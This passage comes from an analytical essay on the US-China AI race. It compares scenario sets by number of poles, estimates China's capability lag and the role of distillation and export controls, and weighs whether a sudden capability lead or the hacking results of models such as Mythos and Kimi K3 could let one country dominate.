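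These are good reasons for including two countries, but Ding is right that they do not reduce the possible outcomes to two.

### A set for countries without frontier models

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, October 2026) is the newest set. It addresses middle powers, countries with real resources and influence that are well behind the United States and China in AI. It was written for the Carnegie Endowment, which doesn't sell AI products. The paper begins with Anthropic extending access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Washington later lifted the restriction, but foreign governments had seen how easily they could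 lose access.

The two axes are the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. The premium is different from a capability lag, because the same lag matters more for some uses than for others. A model that is a year behind may do everything a tax office needs, so the office would gain little from the best one. A one-year lag could be disastrous for an agency defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest model.

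Fast progress and a large premium produce Chokepoint World. In this scenario, large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, leading companies find ways to stop distillation, and the United States keeps its advantage in chips, partly by enforcing export controls. American models pull quickly ahead of Chinese ones, which gives Washington the motive and the means to decide who may use the American models. The other combinations produce Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. The authors think some strategies would work in several of the four worlds, above all finding a part of the AI supply chain that others cannot do without.

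Phillips-Robins and colleagues set no dates, and neither of their axes concerns which country leads. The premium could be large because one country is far ahead of the rest or because two are. That simplification may be sensible for a government deciding whether to build or buy a model, because what it can get from cheap alternatives matters more to it than which country leads. But a government worried about being cut off would want to know how many sellers there are.

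### How many poles the scenarios contain

The table below sorts all 26 scenarios by number of poles. The dominant power in a unipolar scenario is the United States, with or without its allies, unless the table lists China.

| Set and horizon | Unipolar | Bipolar | Multipolar | Not settled, or no state dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, no date | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads; The New '90s; Authoritarian Advantage (China) | Cold War 2; The Corked Bottle | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup; Mushroom Cloud Computing |
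| OpenAI, two years | America's AI Century; Global AI with Chinese Characteristics (China) | The US Standard; China's AI+ World | None | None |
| Sullivan and Feldman, no date | Worlds Two, Four and Six | Worlds One, Five, Seven and Eight | World Three | None |
| Anthropic, 2028 | Commanding American and allied lead | Neck and neck | None | None |
| Carnegie, no date | Chokepoint World | None | None | Tiered Access; Transform or Die; Adopt for Advantage |

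Some of these placements are debatable. RAND's coalition of democracies counts as one pole only while its members act together. World One starts as a contest between two powers and could end with one. Three of the Carnegie worlds are in the last column because their axes don't specify who leads.

Ten scenarios are unipolar, nine are bipolar and two are multipolar. These totals don't indicate how likely each outcome is, because they depend on how many scenarios each source contributes. Sullivan and Feldman use three yes-or-no questions, which produce eight scenarios whether or not all eight are plausible, while Anthropic contributes two.

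The eight scenarios of American dominance also differ a great deal. In The New '90s, AI is better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes control of development and keeps the technology from spreading widely. In America's AI Century, the United States leads because its AI spreads everywhere. Anthropic's first scenario combines wide export to friendly countries with strict denial to China, and World Two depends on China staying out of the race. "American leadership" could describe all four, but a government pursuing it would restrict its best models in the first case and promote their sale worldwide in the second.

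"Multipolar" can mislead in the same way. Pavel and colleagues call their coalition scenario multipolar because companies in several countries build AGI, but in it the United States and its allies still widen their lead. The number of countries that can develop a technology can differ from the number that become great powers because of it.

### The missing third power

In the two multipolar scenarios, The Wild Frontier and World Three, AI spreads to many states, companies and armed groups, with no recognisable third pole. The main concern is the danger these actors pose. No scenario has India, a united Europe or a group of middle powers as an independent AI power. When RAND has Europe and Japan build AGI, they do so as partners of the United States. Sullivan and Feldman write that they would adjust their questions if other actors emerged. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington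 think tank CNAS, also covers only the United States and China.

The distribution of compute is one good reason to leave out a third power. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* adds that rapid progress in AI may widen the gap between middle powers and the two leaders, though it also warns the leaders that they will continue to depend on other countries for resources. The audience matters too, because most of these authors are advising the US government, which has one main rival in AI. A set that leaves out a third power from the start is not evidence that none will appear. The sets also don't count the companies that Segal treats as geopolitical actors.

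Two European sets are mainly about other things, so they do not fill the gap. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, then varies adoption, the effect on jobs and cooperation between countries. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also has five, ranging from a new "AI winter" of stalled progress to an intelligence explosion.

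A Chinese scenario set would be especially useful, since Sullivan and Feldman build a third of their framework on a guess about Chinese strategy. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, though not a scenario set, shows how the contest can look from China. In its account, American policy keeps changing. The Biden administration promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies, but it kept widening the controls to cover chipmaking equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory. In President Trump's second term, the Fudan author sees a shift from restricting China's access to technology towards competing for dominance over the global AI ecosystem. If Chinese leaders see it this way, their decision to race may be partly a response to American controls, and Washington could not treat it as a separate unknown.

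### Four recurring questions

The five sets differ, but they all deal with the same four questions. One is whether AI progress will accelerate. Sullivan and Feldman make this an axis of their scenarios, based on whether progress leads to superintelligence. Carnegie also makes it an axis, but bases it on how fast the frontier moves. RAND assumes that AGI will transform the world, and Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so neither is much help to a planner who suspects that progress will stall.

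Another question is who has the compute. This is one of OpenAI's axes, is central to Anthropic's argument, and separates two of RAND's scenarios. In Cold War 2, AGI takes so much money, power and hardware that only the two largest countries can compete, while in The Wild Frontier it is cheap and almost anyone can. A discovery that made training far less expensive could therefore end a bipolar world even if no government changed its policy.

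The sets also differ on how much it matters who spreads AI fastest. OpenAI says faster adoption can outweigh an advantage in compute. Anthropic ranks adoption below model quality but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by using them better. Sullivan and Feldman say that having the most advanced models matters most if superintelligence is coming and is hard to copy, but that if AI is bounded and easy to copy, the main contest is over whose systems other countries use.

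The last question is whether rivals can copy a lead, which affects the answers to the other three. If they can, extra compute gives only a short advantage, and adoption matters more. If they cannot, even a modest lead could grow. The Carnegie paper points out that progress driven by huge amounts of compute would probably be fast and also favour the leading country, so some combinations of answers are more plausible than others.

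Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reduces the possible futures to two, one in which a few leading companies extend their lead and another in which open models remain good enough for most purposes. Anthropic believes Washington can bring about the first. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) disputes this, noting that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to 2–3 months while the United States tightened its export controls.

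## Why China has stayed close behind

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months. Most evaluators who measure the lag in months put it between four and eight, though the Asia Society estimates two to three. A bipolar outcome depends on both the compute lead and the small gap. If China fell years behind, the United States would be the only pole, and if China no longer needed many chips to keep up, other countries could probably catch up too.

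### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), both estimate how many months China is behind the US. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports rankings by the testing company Artificial Analysis, from which a third estimate follows.

| Source | Models compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
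| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Artificial Analysis rankings | Kimi K3 and public American models | July 2026 | Roughly 1 to 3 months, from release dates |

Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into a single Capabilities Index. To measure China's lag on a given day, its analysts take the best Chinese model's score and find the last date on which the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

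For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The four-month figure uses a lenient rule, under which an open model has caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of simulated reruns of the data. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. The lag is about seven months if it is calculated from the average gap of 8 points and the 14 points a year by which Epoch AI finds the frontier has risen since September 2024.

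The lowest figure in the table comes from Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked it above GPT-5.5, which was twelve weeks old, and below Anthropic's Fable 5, which had come out in June, so the lag was between one and three months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models at intervals, so an analyst measuring the lag has to choose whether to compare the Chinese model with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through all the scores.

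The Chinese model Kimi K3 changed many people's minds about how far China is behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China trailed by six to twelve months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". But the blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

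Both can be right, because a follower is closest to the frontier on the day it releases a model. If the frontier moves steadily, the follower's lag grows until its next release, so its average lag is the lag at release plus half the time between releases. A company that trails by two months at release and releases every six months, as Moonshot usually does, is on average five months behind. China's average lag is somewhat shorter than that of any one company, since several companies release models at different times.

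News reports often express the gap as a percentage of test scores instead. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June, and in October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. None of these percentages can be read as a time lag. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, a difference of only 5 percent, but the frontier takes nearly seven months to rise that far.

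### Benchmarks, real use and unreleased models

A single figure also hides how much results vary by task. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead a ranking of website code based on human preferences, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 got about 39 percent right, far behind the leaders. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents, but CAISI judged it to be behind the American frontier overall.

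Hacking is another weak spot. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that it was still the best open-weight model on these tasks, and suggests that distillation may explain its weakness. A model trained on another model's answers may learn little about subjects the other model refuses to discuss.

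Models can also be less useful in practice than their scores suggest. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. The forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* includes two different assessments of Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's slightly older Opus 4.6. Artificial Analysis scored them 54 and 53 respectively, which suggests a lag of under two months. But one commenter predicts that programmers in a blind trial would strongly prefer Opus, while admitting there are no hard figures. A proper blind trial would be more useful than another benchmark, since companies and armies care about the work a model does for them.

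Comparisons of public models also leave out the models that companies hold back. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, two months before it released Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was better than Kimi K3, China's lag in July was about three months even on the most favourable measure. Chinese companies may hold models back too, and Anthropic thinks their laboratories are starting to keep their best work proprietary. The lag behind unreleased models matters most if AI is used to build better AI, because a laboratory can use its best internal model to develop the next one long before any customer sees it.

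### How a follower keeps up

A follower knows what has already worked. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, about four months later. Published research spreads methods even more directly, and China has many people who can use them. According to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index, China accounts for 41 percent of top AI papers.

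Chinese developers also train their models with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, less than a tenth of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ that OpenAI used for GPT-5, released the previous August. Kimi K2.5 still came within two points of GPT-5 on the Capabilities Index. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which the American company xAI trained with an estimated 86 times as much compute. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

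Anthropic objects that efficiency is no substitute for compute, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that produce better methods, and a better method is worth more to a company with more chips. This is a good reason to expect the United States to stay ahead, but a weaker reason to expect the gap to widen, because a follower can adopt many of the leader's methods without repeating the failed experiments behind them.

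Open-weight releases help Chinese developers learn from one another. Once a company publishes a model, universities and rival companies can study it and train it further, so a good idea in one laboratory soon reaches the rest. Open-weight releases also attract users abroad, which is a separate source of power.

### Distillation and how much it explains

Distillation saves the developers of the weaker model, or "student", much of the work of producing good training examples. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that the practice had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was appealing because a team could pay for a difficult answer once and then reuse it many times.

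Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers who use it still need advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters investigation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. They warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could end up dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

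Distillation is legal and common around the world, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competing models. The dispute is about scale and permission. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot in September 2026, and that OpenAI accused users connected to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. The US government made a broader accusation against Chinese companies the same month. Anthropic's figure suggests very heavy use but does not show how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude.

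A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

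Some American researchers are also sceptical of the campaign against distillation. In ChinAI, Ding cites the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, who argued that Anthropic's broad language could hurt the American AI ecosystem. American developers distil models too, so a rule aimed at Moonshot could easily apply to them. Ding adds that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books may not be the right one to complain. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but it doesn't affect how much Chinese developers gain from distillation.

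The efficiency figures also do not show how much copying has helped China keep up, since distillation could be one reason Moonshot needed so little compute. The best test is whether the lag grows as American companies make copying harder, which they began to do in 2026.

### The American measures of 2026

DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that the Trump administration responded with threats after Kimi K3 came out in July, and it also reports accusations of intellectual-property theft. At first, the companies did more than the government. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic in October stopped users from altering a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning, and strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. By mid-October, Washington had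 not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. Its main restrictions on Chinese models were bans on government purchases.

Since 19 November, the US government has required data centres outside the United States to have a licence to supply Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power from advanced American chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes this rule and American AI companies' safeguards as a joint attack on tactics that Chinese developers have long relied on.

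There are early signs that the safeguards are working. Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter attributes the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and expects the new rule to push the release into early 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. By the formula above, a one-year interval would add three months to its average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last.

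This evidence is thin, since it comes from a few anonymous people and companies miss release dates for many reasons. Moonshot has also reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta, which gets around part of the problem. Safeguards at two companies will not do much if a third sells access to a model that is nearly as good. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, with 750 billion parameters and a new design that the company says lets it match models three or four times as large. If the average lag is still four to eight months at the end of 2027, despite effective safeguards at every leading American company, distillation was probably not the main reason China kept up.

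### What would break the two-power outcome

A forecast of two AI powers, with China close behind the United States, holds only if copying remains cheaper than inventing, China gets enough compute to copy, and its lag stays too short to matter militarily.

Copying is cheap at present, as the comparison between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 suggests. It would become much more expensive if American companies kept their best models from the public or learned to sell access without giving away anything useful for training. That would favour the United States and could leave it as the only pole. But all its leading companies would have to take part, and they would lose revenue by withholding their best models. The bipolar world could also end if copying became much cheaper. If a good student model needed only a small data centre, China would keep up easily, but so would many other countries and companies.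 Sullivan and Feldman's World Three, in which powerful AI spreads to almost everyone, starts this way.

China's need for compute is growing. GLM-5.5 is to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and larger models generally take more compute to train and run. Chinese developers are scaling up just as the United States restricts the foreign data centres that some of them use. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. Z.ai has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. If the new rule holds, the United States gains unless Chinese chipmakers can fill the gap. In that case China becomes a second AI power that the United States cannot remove by withholding licences, and its large pool of researchers might eventually help it take the lead.

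Whether a lag of a few months matters militarily depends on how quickly armed forces can use a new model. Anthropic expects that a government could field new abilities in targeting or drone swarms within weeks. Ding replies that Anthropic's evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where development cycles have shrunk to weeks, and that people have overhyped AI's role in drones there. He found in his research on electricity that armies took decades to adapt to it, and that its biggest effects were in communications, transport and logistics rather than weapons. If AI follows that pattern, a country that gets each model seven months late loses very little.

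The capability gap between US and Chinese models depends on the pace of progress as well as the lag in months. Epoch AI finds that models without step-by-step reasoning improve by 6 points a year on its index, so a seven-month lag at that pace equals 3.5 points. At the frontier's present pace of 14 points a year, the same lag equals about 8. China could therefore stay seven months behind while the gap kept growing. If the gap became large enough to decide a conflict, the leading country would have the advantage. That country is the United States today, but it would be China if Chinese developers moved ahead.

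Ding's historical argument is weakest for cyber operations, because a government can use a better hacking model without building any new equipment. With access to Mythos Preview, the Firefox browser's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. A country that had such a model several months before its rival could repair its own software while breaking into its rival's. Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that many of the systems in the Firefox project were fairly well protected. Even so, a lead of a few months could matter in cyber operations well before it matters on a battlefield, and hacking is one of the areas where Kimi K3 was clearly behind.

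## Could a sudden capability lead make one country dominant?

A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI progress suddenly sped up in the leading country. A capability discontinuity is a jump in one side's AI ability far above the trend. Some analysts expect one as soon as AI can do AI research, and they think the first country to reach that point could dominate all the others.

### The argument and where it came from

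In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals. His answer depended on how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before any rival starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably make the transition at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

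Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI investment fund, applied this to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31 of its own. If AI improved fast enough, he thought a lead of "mere months" might be enough.

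By 2026 this way of thinking was common in Washington. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Researchers are more doubtful. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) accept that the United States might get powerful AI well before anyone else, but say it is not at all clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible.

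Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the argument the "dominance doctrine" and break it into steps. It comes down to five premises:

1. AI that does AI research greatly speeds up AI progress.
2. One country reaches that point first.
3. Its rivals cannot copy the result in time.
4. The lead converts quickly into economic and military power.
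5. Rivals cannot or will not stop the leader.

All five steps have to be true for the conclusion to hold. If each had a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have only about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵). The 70 percent is just an illustration of how someone can find every step plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that research will speed up dramatically because AI labour grows so much faster than human labour. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing about 4.5 times a year, that better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, and that improvements made after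 training added another factor of three, for a combined increase of more than 30 times a year. AI's growth barely affects the total while AI does only a small part of the world's research, but once AI does about as much as people do, the total starts to grow at close to AI's own rate. They conclude that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade, with mathematics and computer science moving fastest and fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development, moving less.

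AI research is partly programming and partly slow experiments, since researchers have to test their ideas in training runs that take time and chips. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why this matters. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. For a fivefold speed-up, AI has to take over at least four-fifths of the work, even if it does its part instantly.

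AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing progress are arguably visible already. Jeffrey Ding describes in ChinAI how three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. Programming became much faster, but for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor output, and their main job became designing the environment and feedback for their AI agents.

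Progress has also sped up in at least one closely measured field. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI, the British government's tester, estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released that spring exceeded even that trend. More chips and money could explain much of this, so it doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development. There is very strong evidence that AI helps with AI research, but much weaker evidence that it makes that research five or more times faster.

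### What a nine-month lead turns into

Suppose the leader is nine months ahead, and a country's AI research runs five times as fast once its models cross some threshold. The table shows progress from that threshold, in months of research at the old pace.

| Calendar month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9 | 9 |
| 9 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 18 | 90 | 45 | 45 |

When the follower crosses the threshold in month 9, the leader is ahead by 45 months of progress at the old pace, five times the original gap. Both then move at the same speed, so the gap in ability stops growing. The follower reaches the leader's month 9 level in month 18, so it is still nine calendar months behind.

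Believers in the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, expect the gap to keep growing. That requires a further assumption, such as that research keeps accelerating. If the leader's research ran 25 times as fast as the old pace after those first 45 months of progress, then in month 18 the leader would have made 270 months of progress and the follower 45. The gap in ability would be 225 months, but the follower would still reach each point nine calendar months after the leader.

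The calendar lag itself grows only if the follower speeds up less than the leader, which is quite plausible because China has about one-seventh of the American compute. If China's research ran only three times as fast after the threshold, it would need 15 months to make the 45 months of progress that the leader made in nine. Its lag would then be 15 months and would keep rising. The leader could also lengthen the lag by cutting off the follower's chip supply or damaging its data centres while it is ahead.

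The lag could also shrink if the follower rents the leader's models and uses them for its own research. If that doubled the follower's pace, it would cross the threshold after four and a half months, when the leader was ahead by 22.5 months of progress at the old pace instead of 45. To prevent this, the leader would have to stop selling the models that are most useful for research. Theft is a bigger threat to the lead. Aschenbrenner thought American companies' security was so poor in 2024 that China could steal the key algorithms or the model itself, and Rendall and colleagues cite others who think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

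It is hard to know how large a gap would be decisive, but Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War gives some idea. He puts the American lead in that war at 20 to 30 years of military technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of technological progress in a decade, or ten times the previous pace. At that rate, a nine-month lead would be worth 7.5 years of progress at the old pace, and a two-year lead would be worth 20. For nine months to be worth 20 years, technology would have to move about 27 times as fast as before. So Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of a year or more fits their forecast reasonably well, at least for the longer leads, but his claim about a lead of only months requires much faster progress than they forecast.

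### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

The closest thing to a capability discontinuity so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend.

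The index mostly measures exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so some of the increase may only reflect more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

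In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Mythos was not a break in the trend, given the time that had passed and the model's larger size. He does count the renewed ability to build larger models as a break. Rivals can match a lead that comes from model size more easily than one that comes from a secret method, because anyone with enough chips can build a bigger model.

Another American company may have caught up within weeks. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI found the ordinary GPT-5.5 clearly weaker at exploits. It explains that some comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

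Chinese developers took longer. In the joint American and British tests in July, Kimi K3 failed on all 41 tasks to run the attacker's own code, the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on an average of 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking.

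Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Britain's AISI tested it on three simulated networks and found it comparable to Mythos 5, the modestly better successor that Anthropic released in June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On a small corporate network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026). Ten attempts are too few to show which is better, but they suggest that the two models are similar in ability.

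China therefore matched the April jump in about six months. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, but warned that this could not predict whether they would match Mythos. They did match it, in roughly the estimated time. By then the frontier had moved again, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the hardest of the test networks, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 managed. This resembles the worked example, in which the leader pulls ahead in ability but the calendar lag stays the same.

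There is little public sign that Mythos changed the balance between the United States and China. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, and the White House considered rules for releasing new models. But Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early alarm looked excessive a month later. America's allies may have felt the effects more than China did, because they wanted access and Washington temporarily cut it off in June. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for a world where anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

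This evidence has limits. A government that used Mythos to spy on a rival would keep quiet about it, so such spying could be missing from the public record. The test networks had no people defending them, so the scores do not measure what either model could do to a well-run army. Mythos was also a jump in only one skill and did not involve the runaway research that the dominance argument depends on.

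### From better models to stronger armies

A lead would turn into power only if companies and armed forces adopted the new models quickly. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which affect almost every industry, and found that they typically took decades to spread, as electricity did. They spread slowly because organisations have to restructure to use them. Ding argues in ChinAI that if three engineers at OpenAI had to change how they worked, changing an entire economy or military will take much longer.

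The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if an AI has a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, somebody still has to build the factories, fix the production process and train the units, which involves thousands of decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. He suspects the most important military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which depends on its politics and institutions as well as its models.

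Ding concedes that AI could be different if it improves itself, because that might speed up its spread as well as its abilities. This is a serious concession because AI, unlike electricity, can redesign a factory or write a training manual. Aschenbrenner goes further and expects robots to build more robot factories, so that the leader's economy grows by tens of percent a year.

Some uses of AI also need no factories. Anthropic reports that models are making steady progress on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks, and that even models well short of the frontier will have military uses. That supports the claim that AI converts quickly into power, but it also means a follower with slightly older models gets much of the benefit.

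Nine months is a long time in hacking or intelligence analysis, but very little time to design, build and learn to use a new class of weapon.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter the leader

Even a huge military lead does not give a country control over a rival that can still destroy its cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even this deterrent, because better sensors could find hidden submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missile launchers, and cheap interceptors could shoot down any remaining missiles.

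Fearon disagrees, because the leader would need either a first strike that destroys practically every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence, and nobody can rehearse either in real conditions. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 launchers and each attempt has a 99 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher it is about 90 percent, which still leaves about one chance in ten of nuclear retaliation.

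The defender can make the attacker's job harder by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random or hiding bombs near the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon points to North Korea, which has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons.

The calculation changes if a single action, such as a cyberattack on the command system, can disable all the launchers at once. Fearon thinks such an attack would work only temporarily, and that governments can do more to isolate their command systems from outside networks. He is less confident about conventional war, where a country that could find every intruder in its own systems while shutting down the enemy's communications might do very well for a while, especially against an opponent without nuclear weapons.

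Rendall and colleagues object that people asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against dismissing the danger, but it doesn't justify confidence that the leader would win. On present evidence, Fearon has the better argument. A country could become the only AI power and still be unable to impose its will on China, Russia or the United States.

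### Whether rivals would stop the leader

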